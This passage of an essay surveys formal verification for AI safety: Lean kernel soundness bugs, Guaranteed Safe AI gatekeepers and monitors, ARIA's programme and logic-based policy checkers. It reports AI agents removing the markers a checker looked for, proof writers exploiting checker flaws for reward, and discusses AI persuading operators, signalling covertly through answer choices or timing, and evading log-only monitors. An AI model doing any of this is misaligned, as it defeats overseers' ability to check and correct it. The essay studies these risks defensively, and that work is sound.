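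Gödel's theorem limits what Lean4Lean can establish. A proof in Lean might show that the checker follows Lean's rules, which is comparable to a fidelity claim, but proving that the rules are sound requires further assumptions. Carneiro encounters the same limit when considering whether the checker always finishes, because a proof of this would probably need axioms as strong as those needed to prove Lean's soundness. Some expressions are already known to send Lean's procedure into an endless loop, so he limits the checker to 1,000 nested calls of certain kinds, after which it reports an error. This makes the verifier incomplete but doesn't affect its soundness, and the limit is high enough for all of Mathlib.

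The verification is unfinished. Carneiro (2025) reports correctness proofs for parts of the checker and describes a known gap in the treatment of inductive types, Lean's general method for defining data such as numbers and lists. *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), a POPL abstract from January, reports that nobody had yet formalised the proof that Lean is sound. The attempt had already exposed a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, which the developers fixed.

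### False proofs in 2026

In July 2026 the Lean developers fixed two more soundness bugs in the kernel within a week. Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July credit Patrick Hulin with finding one of them, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit this bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it would have had more direct ways to cheat. Comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs, was not vulnerable.

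The other bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar, who had worked with Fallenstein on HOL, published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The conjecture, which has been open for nearly a century, says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. According to the developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar produced the false proof with AI assistance, and it exploited the kernel's handling of certain inductive types. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

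Machine Logic's blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted the disproof. According to Lean's notes for 28 July, a single proof could exploit both the bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda. Independent checkers protect well against accidental errors, because two programs seldom fail on the same proof by chance, but they protect less well against someone who can study both programs and construct a proof that both wrongly accept.

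In a third case, the flaw was outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting an absurdly short proof of Fermat's last theorem because of a bug in a low-level function for cutting up strings. The security company found the bug, which affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

These bugs had little effect on ordinary mathematics, since proofs written in good faith rarely trigger them. But they matter a great deal if an AI system writes the proofs and is rewarded whenever the checker accepts one. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents removed the markers that a checking program looked for, and a proof-writing system under similar pressure might find a flaw in the kernel without anyone intending it to. A false proof that some controller never opens a valve would also look just like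 a true one, whereas a disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracts suspicion at once. For safety proofs, I would want several checkers, a kernel verified to Milawa's standard, and a search for bugs by systems at least as capable as the one that wrote the proof.

### Proofs and programs written by AI

AI systems can already write a lot of verified code. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues asked language models to write programs from formal specifications, with proofs that a verifier would accept. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language whose verifier fills in much of the proof automatically, on 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and on 27% in Lean. The problem sets differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and today's models are stronger than those of 2025. Most of the problems are small compared with seL4, but the results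 suggest that writing proofs, which took up much of seL4's 25 person-years, may soon stop being the main obstacle.

Writing the specification is harder to delegate. In a recent attack on a program verified in Lean, the attacker found no error in the proven code but could still make the program fail with a kind of input that the specification did not require it to withstand. A second bug was in the C++ code that runs Lean programs. Fonseca and colleagues had found the same pattern nine years earlier.

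Mathematics has a similar division of labour. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, describes a release with 249 pages of papers. An accompanying file lists twelve main results, each with its formal statement in Lean and the axioms it uses. A reader who trusts Lean can skip the proofs, but still has to compare the twelve statements with the claims in the papers, because Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. When the post appeared, only AI agents had reviewed the release, and peer review had not begun.

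The need for checking is growing quickly. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unpublished model, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that the results it had not formalised could contain errors. Lean checks the formalised proofs, so it doesn't matter how the model found them or whether its reasoning was reliable, but somebody has to read the arguments for the other results.

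### Self-modification behind a gate

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies the same arrangement to programs that change themselves. Languages that let a program rewrite its own interpreter used to make it almost impossible to prove anything about what a program would do. In Amin's proposal, anyone, including a language model, may suggest a change, but a small trusted "gate" admits the change only with a proof that it satisfies a stated policy.

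In her example, the policy is that a change may add new behaviour but must preserve what existing programs do. The interpreter normally has no meaning for "apply the number 2 to 3 and 4". One change makes this expression multiply the three numbers, giving 24. The gate accepts it because Lean checks a proof that ordinary expressions, such as 1 + 2, keep their results. The gate rejects another change, which would double every numerical answer, because no such proof exists.

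This policy is much easier to apply than the Gödel machine's rule, because the proposer only has to prove that a change preserves old behaviour, not that it is the best available use of the machine's time. But the policy would also block the repair of a mistake. If the original interpreter added two numbers incorrectly, the correction would be rejected because it would change the result of an existing program.

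Amin's design allows for this because the policy can itself be changed through a second gate, one level up, which has its own policy. She leaves open which combinations of gates and systems can work together. A tower of such gates can revise its rules many times, but each revision still depends on a rule at the level above and on the Lean kernel that checks the proofs. The events of July showed that people sometimes have to repair that kernel from outside.

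## Guaranteed Safe AI: a world model, a specification and a verifier

Amin's gates check how a change to a program affects what the program computes. Much of the harm people fear from AI would happen outside computers, in laboratories, power grids and factories, so a proof that rules it out also needs a mathematical description of the outside world. Several researchers have proposed an approach they call Guaranteed Safe AI, which involves writing such descriptions and letting powerful AI systems act only when there is a proof that the result will be safe.

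### Hardware that refuses to run unproved code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) describe an especially ambitious version. They argue that training AI systems to follow human preferences doesn't protect people from a system deliberately made malicious. A proof might, because even a superintelligent system can't do something that is provably impossible. In a talk the same year, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that he meant proof that the harm is impossible under the laws of physics, not the kind of proof that persuades a judge.

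Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending proof-carrying code from software to machines. A computer chip would run only programs that come with a proof that they comply with the chip's specification. Drones, locks and DNA synthesis machines would contain secure hardware that checks a formal condition before each action, an arrangement they call a provable contract. Suppose a terrorist group wants an AI system to design a deadly virus, a laboratory to make it and drones to spread it. The design program, the chips it runs on, the synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the group would have to defeat every one of these checks.

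Tegmark and Omohundro expect most approved programs not to be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy for proofs. Networks would discover useful methods, and AI tools would then rewrite those methods as ordinary code with a proof attached. People would keep control of the specifications. AI systems could write the code and the proofs, but not the proof checker, which can be very small. One existing checker has 300 lines and can check any proof in ZFC.

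Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the most powerful AI can't fake safety by proving a false theorem. This holds if the formal system is sound, but the program that checks the proofs can have bugs, as Lean's kernel did.

The proposal also includes "meta-contracts", which would control how people create and update other contracts, for example by requiring a vote. The highest meta-contract might encode basic human values. No other contract governs it, so people would have to decide outside the system whether to change it.

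### The three components

In 2024 Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 other researchers in a paper that covers their proposal and several related ones. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
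- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model

The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and err on the side of caution where possible. The specification should reflect the risks society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.

Without a world model, a specification can cover only a program's inputs and outputs. It can require that the program never send the command to open the valve, but not that the boiler never burst. The verifier can check what the AI system proposes without examining how the system arrived at it, so the system can remain a black box. The verifier may also reject any proposal that it can't prove safe, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a verifier.

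For example, suppose the temperature of a storage room must never exceed 50 degrees, and an AI system proposes a program for the heating. According to the world model, if the temperature is x now and the program is running, the temperature an hour later will be

0.9x + 3 + w.

Here w stands for disturbances such as the weather or an open door, and the model assumes that w always lies between −1 and 1. If x is at most 40, then 0.9x is at most 36, so the next temperature is at most 36 + 3 + 1 = 40. By induction, a room that starts at or below 40 degrees stays at or below 40. This proof covers every sequence of disturbances that the model allows and shows that the room never exceeds its limit of 50.

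Suppose the designers were wrong about the disturbances, and w can reach 3. If it stays at 3, a room that starts at 40 degrees warms to 42 after one hour and 43.8 after two. The temperature after n hours is 60 − 20 × 0.9^n, so it passes 50 in the seventh hour and approaches 60. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this room because it assumes that w never exceeds 1.

### Levels of assurance

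Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
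| Specification (0–7) | none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would eventually cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof that people can read and check themselves |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts a verifier as strong only from level 8, where it can quantify how much it has left uncovered after a finite time. A level 6 verifier, like logical induction, gives no guarantee by any particular time. A level 9 verifier proves an upper limit on the probability of failure. A proof that failure is impossible is the special case in which this limit is zero.

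In the storage room, a disturbance of at most 2 can't push the temperature above 50, because 0.9 × 50 + 3 + 2 = 50. Suppose that in the world model, the probability of a larger disturbance in any given hour is at most one in a million. A year has 8,760 hours, so the probability that the room exceeds its limit during the year is at most about 0.9%. This bound is a theorem given the model, but the one-in-a-million figure is an assumption that needs evidence from real rooms.

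The model itself may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an action plan with a safety proof stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If each step is an hour and ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is about 97.6% for a day but only about 0.016% for a year. The true probability may be much higher, since an error in the model doesn't always cause harm. The designers also can't learn ε from a proof inside the model.

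### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro claim that their approach is probably the only way to avoid existential risk. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every statement true in all models of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI system might find and use.

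This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. If a safety property has no proof, the theorem implies only that the property fails in at least one structure that satisfies the axioms, which may not be the one we care about. If the system T is consistent, the contradiction-search program opens the valve only in non-standard models. The valve stays shut in the real world, so even a superintelligent attacker would find nothing to exploit.

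The claim does hold for a computer considered by itself if the computer has finitely many states, as the premise says, because someone could in principle check every state it can reach. But such a proof doesn't need the completeness theorem, and it may be far too long to write down.

The premise doesn't help with the world outside the computer. Suppose the designers of the storage room know only that w lies between −3 and 3. They can't prove that the temperature stays at or below 50, because some rooms that fit this description get hotter. But w might never exceed 1 in their own room. The room would then be safe, and they would be unable to prove it only because they don't know enough about it.

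Omohundro defends the weaker claim that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. He does so in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* by Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper. The claim rests on experience rather than a theorem, and the bug study by Fonseca and colleagues gives it some support. It is a good reason to design systems that have short proofs.

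### The gap between the model and the world

Nora Ammann was replying mainly to two critics, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson objects that proofs can cover only simplified and uncertain representations of the world. His example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs, but no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

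Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, also likes formal verification. But in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he thinks adding a world model only moves the original problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. The statement "the temperature will be below 50" may be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. She aims for a sound over-approximation, a model that allows for everything the real system might do, and usually for much more. If the designers of the storage room believe that w never exceeds 1, they can assume a limit of 2 and still prove that the room stays at or below 50 degrees, so the guarantee holds even if w reaches twice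 the limit they believed.

But a more cautious model also makes safety harder to prove. If the designers assume a limit of 3, they can't prove the room safe, and the verifier will reject a heating program that may in fact be safe. The approach needs limits that are wide enough to be true but still allow a safety proof. A storage room has simple physics, and its owner may have years of temperature records, so such limits should be easy to find. It is much less clear that anyone could find them for a national economy. In a comment on Ammann's reply, one critic calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, and asks for a demonstration. A theorem can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what people will manage to build.

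Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general reason for optimism. They argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. However, planning an attack takes less knowledge than ruling one out. A burglar needs to know about only one unlocked window, so the owner has to know about all of them. An AI system's knowledge may also be spread across its weights in a form that no person can audit.

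Their stronger argument is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that outsiders can challenge them. A company that relies on testing also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but it may never write this down.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AI is feasible and notes that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that present theories seem completely accurate within certain domains, and that the specification can require the system to stay inside them. They acknowledge that physical laws aren't enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells. Ammann limits the approach further, to AI systems that can't discover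 and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, which is a much narrower claim than Tegmark and Omohundro's original one about superintelligence.

An accurate model helps only if it describes the installed machine. Dickson asks how a user could know that the machine's circuits match those in the proof and contain no backdoor. Ammann suggests combining tamper-resistant hardware with cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but this again depends on trusting the hardware.

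### Starting conditions, short horizons and backups

Dickson also argues that a proof about the physical world would require detailed and complete data about its initial state. This would be true if the world model had to predict exactly what happens, but the proof for the storage room only requires that the room start at or below 40 degrees. If the thermometer may be wrong by two degrees, a reading of 38 or less is enough. But the designers have to know how wrong the thermometer can be, because if it reads 38 when the room is at 55, the room has already exceeded its limit.

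Dickson also objects that any guarantees will probably hold only for short periods. Ammann thinks such guarantees could still be very useful. Operators can approve an AI system for a limited time, then shut it down or move it to a safe state unless the verifier approves it again. Short periods also leave less time for errors in the model to accumulate. Even if w is 3 every hour, a storage room that starts at 40 degrees stays below 50 for six hours.

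Operators can also check the model while the system runs. Each hour, a monitor in the storage room can subtract 0.9x + 3, the temperature the model predicts without disturbances, from the measured temperature. If the result, w, is greater than 1, the model is wrong, and the monitor can hand control to a simple backup program that turns the heating off.

Suppose that with the heating off, the temperature changes from x to 0.9x + w. If w never exceeds 5, the room can reach at most 36 + 3 + 5 = 44 degrees before the backup takes over. After that it can never exceed 50, because 0.9 × 50 + 5 = 50. With the monitor and the backup, the room can tolerate disturbances of up to 5, compared with 2 for the original heating program alone.

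Ammann describes a general design of this kind, called the black-box simplex architecture. It combines an advanced controller, which may be very hard to understand, with a simpler and more cautious one. The verifier checks, a couple of steps ahead, that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety. If the check fails, the cautious controller takes over, so the verifier doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller will always be safe.

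The guarantee for the storage room holds only if w stays within its limits, and the monitor checks that condition. The critic who asked for a demonstration likes monitoring but says a real guarantee would make it pointless, which would be a fair objection if the guarantee were unconditional.

Monitoring and backups rest on assumptions too. A disturbance of more than 11 would take the room from 40 degrees to above its limit within an hour, before the monitor could respond. A faulty thermometer might report normal temperatures while the room overheats. Some systems have no simple safe state. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller can't just switch off on a motorway. A backup controller also can't recall a virus once someone has released it.

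### Can anyone prove that DNA is safe?

The disagreement is sharpest over biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds interprets this as proving that a sequence is harmless to humans, and says such a proof would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He notes that scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

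Omohundro replies, again in a comment on Ammann's post, that they never meant a machine to work out which sequences are harmless. A biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the machine would provably refuse to make anything else. This seems feasible, at least for the software, because comparing a sequence with a list is simple. But all the biological knowledge is then in the list. If the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it and still comply with its specification. A laboratory that wants to make something new also has to wait for the board to approve it.

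Ammann suggests a test that could cover new sequences. She argues that we could guarantee that a virus can't infect a human without simulating a whole body, by checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus enter. The test over-approximates the danger, so it would wrongly reject some useful products, including certain gene therapies. She admits that the wider defence system she bases on this idea is beyond current capabilities.

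Her test would show only whether a sequence can infect humans, not whether it is harmless. A virus that destroys wheat could cause a famine without infecting any people. Proof that a sequence can't infect humans would be valuable, but a specification that treated it as proof of harmlessness would be inadequate.

### Language models and the people who use them

Hatfield-Dodds says that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Proofs about idealised real numbers may also be irrelevant to actual computers, which round their results. Ammann largely agrees, but says that Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't try to prove anything about the weights of large models. In the storage room example, the verifier checks the heating program that the AI system proposes, so the length of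 the proof doesn't depend on how many parameters the system has.

This approach works when an AI system produces a finished product that can be checked, but less well when people want to use the system directly. Ammann says it isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. It also fits poorly where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do. An electricity company can reliably bound the total demand of a million households, even though it can't predict when one family will switch on the oven. Ammann therefore expects the method to suit power grids, supply chains and similar systems.

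Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model people by listing what each person might do, without assigning probabilities. The verifier then has to prove safety for every possibility on the list. This has the same difficulty as the limit on w. If the list includes someone opening the valve by hand, the verifier can't prove that the valve stays shut. If the list leaves this out, the proof doesn't cover the case where the AI system talks someone into opening it.

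Ammann says the approach is meant for AI systems capable of exploiting human psychology, so manipulation is a serious concern. She proposes limiting how much the AI system can communicate. If the specification has only one correct solution and the verifier requires a proof of this, the AI system can only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. Many heating programs would keep the storage room safe, so the designers would have to add a rule that singles one out, such as choosing the cheapest and breaking ties in alphabetical order. If they instead let the AI system choose among eight acceptable programs, its choice could convey three bits.

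A thousand one-bit answers could still carry about as much information as 125 characters of ordinary text. A commenter on Ammann's post suggests limiting the total number of bits, but notes that nobody knows what number is safe and that an AI system could also signal through how long it takes to answer. Another asks how much economically valuable work consists of tasks with a single, formally checkable solution. If the share is small, companies will want to use the same AI systems without the restriction.

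Hatfield-Dodds raises a similar worry about replacing AI systems with verified software. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, because they think neural networks are better than other programs at learning but no better at running what they have learned. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at the things machine learning does best, and says that the risks of any systems left unreplaced would still have to be addressed. He also points out that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the reply. A gatekeeper prevents this only if the replies have to pass through it.

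### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has backed the approach with £59 million. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, David Dalrymple led the work at first and then became a technical adviser, and Ammann succeeded him as director. The programme began in mid-2024 and will run until the end of 2027.

*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis for the programme from May 2026, summarises the original plan. ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified gatekeeper. One part of the programme would develop tools for writing models and proofs, another would train AI systems to use those tools, and a third would apply the results.

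Two of these parts have since changed. ARIA had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI systems, but it moved the money to the tools because general-purpose models improved faster than it had expected. It then cancelled the planned second phase of applications to physical systems and shifted the focus to cybersecurity. The first-phase projects continue. In one, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

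ARIA says the applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan assumed that dangerous AI systems might not become openly available, which ARIA says progress in AI has disproved. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. Neither reason involves a failed proof. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI systems whose owners put them behind it, however good its mathematics is. The cancellation also means the programme will provide less evidence on whether Dickson is right about physical systems.

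The evidence is better for cybersecurity. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems such as a manned helicopter. The main obstacle has been the work of writing proofs for larger systems, which she expects AI to reduce. ARIA's funding call, open until 1 July 2026, invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

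The thesis leaves open much that a fully fixed system would settle at the start. Engineers already use many formal languages, such as differential equations for continuous change and Markov processes for chance events. Ammann declines to build any single one into the tools, because this would limit what people could later describe. The programme instead aims for a common framework in which people can define and combine new modelling languages. She also expects people to keep revising models, specifications and guarantees as they learn more. She wants AI tools to help by finding surprising cases that a draft specification allows.

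The proof checker would remain small and trusted while AI systems do the difficult searching. Often the AI systems would look for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that makes a proof easy to check. In the storage room, the certificate is the number 40. An AI system might first guess 30, but the checker would reject it because a room at 30 degrees can reach 27 + 3 + 1 = 31 an hour later. Once somebody finds 40, one line of arithmetic confirms it. For a power grid controlled by a neural network, the certificate might itself be a neural network.

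As proving becomes easier, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people have to examine these especially carefully. Once the checker has accepted the arithmetic for the storage room, nobody needs to recheck it, but people still have to decide whether w really stays between −1 and 1 and whether 50 degrees is the right limit. If the owner starts using the room for a medicine that spoils above 25 degrees, the old proof will still be correct but won't keep the medicine from spoiling. Somebody has to notice the problem, change the specification and ask for a new heating program.

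## Fixed rules as overseers: policy checkers and the input they need from outside

The specification for a heated storage room can be a single number, but a company that lets an AI system deal with its customers may have a hundred pages of rules. Li and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada's chatbot, which told a passenger that it was fine to travel first and apply for a discount later, although the airline's rules didn't permit this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

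A formal policy checker is a program meant to prevent this. It stores the rules as logical formulas, checks each answer or action of the AI system against them, and blocks any that breaks them. The rules stay fixed while the system runs.

### From a written rule to a refusal

The simplest way to make a language model follow a policy is to include the policy in its instructions. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) calls this "policy-as-prompt". The alternative, "policy-as-code", translates both the policy and the case in question into a program.

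Suppose an airline's policy is that customers must claim a discount before they travel. In logic, this becomes a condition on every claim c:

approved(c) → claim date(c) < travel date(c).

A customer who flew on 3 May asks for the discount on 5 May, and the AI agent proposes to approve it. The checker looks up both dates, finds that the request came after the flight, and blocks the approval. For longer policies, the checker may use an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of formulas about numbers and yes-or-no facts can all be true together.

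The incompleteness theorems are not an obstacle for most company policies, which only add and compare amounts and dates. Questions of this kind fall within Presburger arithmetic, a decidable theory of addition, so a solver can in principle answer all of them.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a checker that admits or refuses each tool call an agent proposes, such as sending a message or making a payment. The checker uses a policy that people have reviewed, a trusted record of the current state, and the history of the run, which it needs for rules such as "no more than three refunds per customer". The checking procedure comes with a proof, but its guarantees hold only if the formal policy and the trusted inputs are right.

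### What the checkers achieve

Amazon Web Services sells a policy checker called Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in August 2025. A customer uploads a policy document, and language models turn it into variables and logical rules for the customer to review. When a chatbot later answers a question, language models translate the exchange into the same variables, and a solver determines whether the answer agrees with the rules. Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", which is its own figure for the best case. At that rate, a service that checks 10,000 answers a day would still misjudge about 100 of them.

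*PL-Guard* (2026) reports test results for a research system that judges the facts and applies the rules in separate steps. A language model first estimates how likely each relevant fact is, such as whether the user is asking for help with violence. If the model gives "True" a score of 0.6 and "False" a score of 0.2, the estimated probability is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities, then applies the rules. For example, if a rule forbids answers where two independent facts both hold, and their probabilities are 75% and 80%, the probability of a violation is 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%.

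The researchers tested the system on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe. The original model complied with 22.0% of the unsafe requests. With the checker, this fell to 0.5%, compared with 6.0% when a second language model acted as judge. But the checker refused 14.4% of the harmless requests, while the judge refused 5.2%. XSTest has 200 unsafe and 250 harmless requests, so the checker stopped about 11 more unsafe answers than the judge and refused about 23 more harmless requests.

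The comparison reports only one setting for each method, so a stricter judge might have done just as well. Another language model also scored the results. The clearer advantage of the logical design is that an auditor can see which fact and which rule led to a refusal.

### Which steps have a proof

*interwhen* (2026) uses a language model to turn a written policy into a formal specification. The model then writes a checker in Lean and a proof that the checker matches the specification. The proof does not show that the specification matches the written policy.

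Suppose the model translates "before they travel" as "claim date ≤ travel date". The checker will provably follow this formula, and it will give the right verdict on every claim except those made on the day of travel. Testers who never try a same-day claim won't notice the mistake.

One way to check a translation is to turn the formula back into English and compare it with the original. *FOL-Proof* (2026) lists several systems that do this. But this check can miss an ambiguity. For example, "Passengers may bring a pet or a musical instrument" doesn't make clear whether a passenger may bring both, and the formulas for both readings may translate back into the same English sentence.

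*FOL-Proof* instead uses a fixed program to work out which readings the grammar allows. A solver then checks whether the language model's formula is logically equivalent to one of them. This can catch a formula that matches no reading, but only the airline can say which reading it meant.

| Step in the fare example | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The formulas express the airline's policy | human review and comparison of translations |
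| The checker follows the formulas | a machine-checked proof, as in *interwhen* |
| The logical facts describe the AI's answer or action | the fields of a tool call, or a language model's reading of free text |
| The dates in the booking system are correct | trust in the database and its staff |
| The verdict follows from the rules and facts | a solver |
| The rules cover everything that matters | experience and review |

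Using a system often reveals failures that its checks don't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured, so the company paused access and built new evaluations. A policy checker can have similar gaps. If its only rule is about fares, it won't stop a chatbot from promising a free hotel room.

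### Two runs with the same record

Li and colleagues study when an overseer needs information from outside the AI system. They define the system's record as all the inputs, internal states, outputs and logs it can read. They prove (Proposition 1) that if two possible runs leave exactly the same record, but the system kept to its goal in only one of them, no monitor that reads only this record can judge both runs correctly. The monitor gets the same input both times, so it gives the same verdict, which is wrong for one of the runs. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

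For example, suppose a coding agent has to update a particular service that it can reach only through an alias. In one run the alias leads to the right service and in another it leads to a different one, but the agent receives the same messages in both. Only information about where the alias leads can distinguish the two runs. Similarly, a fabricated reference in a paper can look just like a real one until somebody searches the literature.

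Li and colleagues introduce this result by way of Gödel's theorems and Turing's ordinal logics, and write that oversight "faces the same divide", but the two problems are different. In the alias example, the true address is missing. A simple program that can look it up will settle the question, and mathematical skill won't help without it. With the contradiction-search program for T, no fact is missing, because the code determines whether the valve ever opens, but T can't prove the answer.

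Proposition 1 also applies to people. Its proof works for any rule that assigns verdicts to records, and Li and colleagues note that the rule doesn't have to be computable. A person who reads only the agent's logs therefore faces the same limit as a program that reads them. More generally, a record plus extra information is enough for a correct verdict exactly when no two possible runs have the same record and extra information but different correct verdicts. This holds whether the extra information comes from a person, a sensor or a database.

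Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-or-Stop*, test an automatic source of such evidence. When a coding agent reports that it has tested its work, their system treats the report as a claim and moves the work to the next stage only if there is fresh, machine-checkable evidence about the current version of the code. They call this evidence "proof", but it doesn't prove that the code is correct.

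In one experiment, researchers planted faults and counted cases where a fault spread in code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. This happened in 31 of 1,800 cases with a simple loop, 14 with a reviewer whose approval the system didn't enforce, and 2 of 1,800 with the gate. The experiment covered only 24 tasks and one family of models, but it suggests that enforcing a check matters as well as having one.

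Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to determine for each deployment whether indistinguishable runs of this kind exist. There may be none for a fare rule with trusted dates, in which case the checker can work without outside help during operation.

The paper's broader conclusion, that human judgment is an "ineliminable structural requirement", follows from how Li and colleagues define the problem, not from Proposition 1. They consider only AI systems that serve human purposes, and they define the goal as a standard set by an authorised person or institution, so people have authority over the goal. This position is reasonable and consistent with the Air Canada ruling.

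### Keeping a goal forever

Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide for every AI system whether it will keep its goal forever. The proof works like Alfonseca and colleagues' argument about harmful programs, except that if the program it runs halts, the system switches to a different goal instead of doing harm.

They infer that oversight has to check systems during operation because nobody can provide complete certification in advance. As with the other undecidability results, this doesn't follow for a particular system, such as the seL4 kernel. Checking during operation can detect a change of goal when it happens, but it can't provide the guarantee that the theorem rules out, that no change will happen later.

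In their supplement, Li and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't cover restricted classes of systems or verifiers that may decline to answer. It also doesn't cover behavior over a fixed number of steps, which one can check by simulation.

Any outside source that made complete certification possible could also be used to solve the halting problem. Li and colleagues say a separate argument is needed to establish whether a human could be such a source, and they don't give one. The Lucas–Penrose argument doesn't settle the question either. But a person can find out where an alias leads, explain whether the airline accepts claims on the day of travel, or authorise a new rule without solving an undecidable problem.

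### How far apart to place the checks

For long tasks, Li and colleagues derive a limit on how much work an AI system should do between outside checks. They divide the task into units, such as one cycle of editing and testing code. Suppose each unit is correct with probability at least p, provided all the earlier ones were. A run of L units is then entirely correct with probability at least p^L. If this probability has to be at least τ, taking logarithms gives the longest permitted run:

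L* = floor(ln τ / ln p).

"Floor" means rounding down to a whole number. For p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the fraction is about 13.5, so L* is 13. Thirteen units are all correct with probability at least 51.3%, but for fourteen that lower bound is 48.8%. If p rises to 0.99, L* becomes 68. If p stays at 0.95 but τ rises to 0.9, L* is 2.

With τ = 0.5, almost half the runs between checks may contain an error, so the approach depends on the checks to repair those errors. Li and colleagues also require checks before irreversible actions, because a later check can't undo an explosion. The value of p has to hold in every situation the model covers, including one where the system deliberately misbehaves at a rare moment, and an average from ordinary tests doesn't guarantee that.

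The formula doesn't show that frequent checks are better than a single check at the end. Suppose a task has 100 units, and each check repairs an existing error with probability 99%. With checks every 13 units, the probability that at least one of the eight checks leaves an error is at most 3.83%, compared with at most 0.99% for a single final check.

Li and colleagues warn against using these bounds to compare the two schedules, because a later check may repair an error that an earlier one missed. The calculation also assumes that a check works as well after 100 units as after 13. If the final check repaired errors only 90% of the time, its bound would rise to about 9.9%. The case for frequent checks therefore depends on how quickly errors become harder to find and repair.

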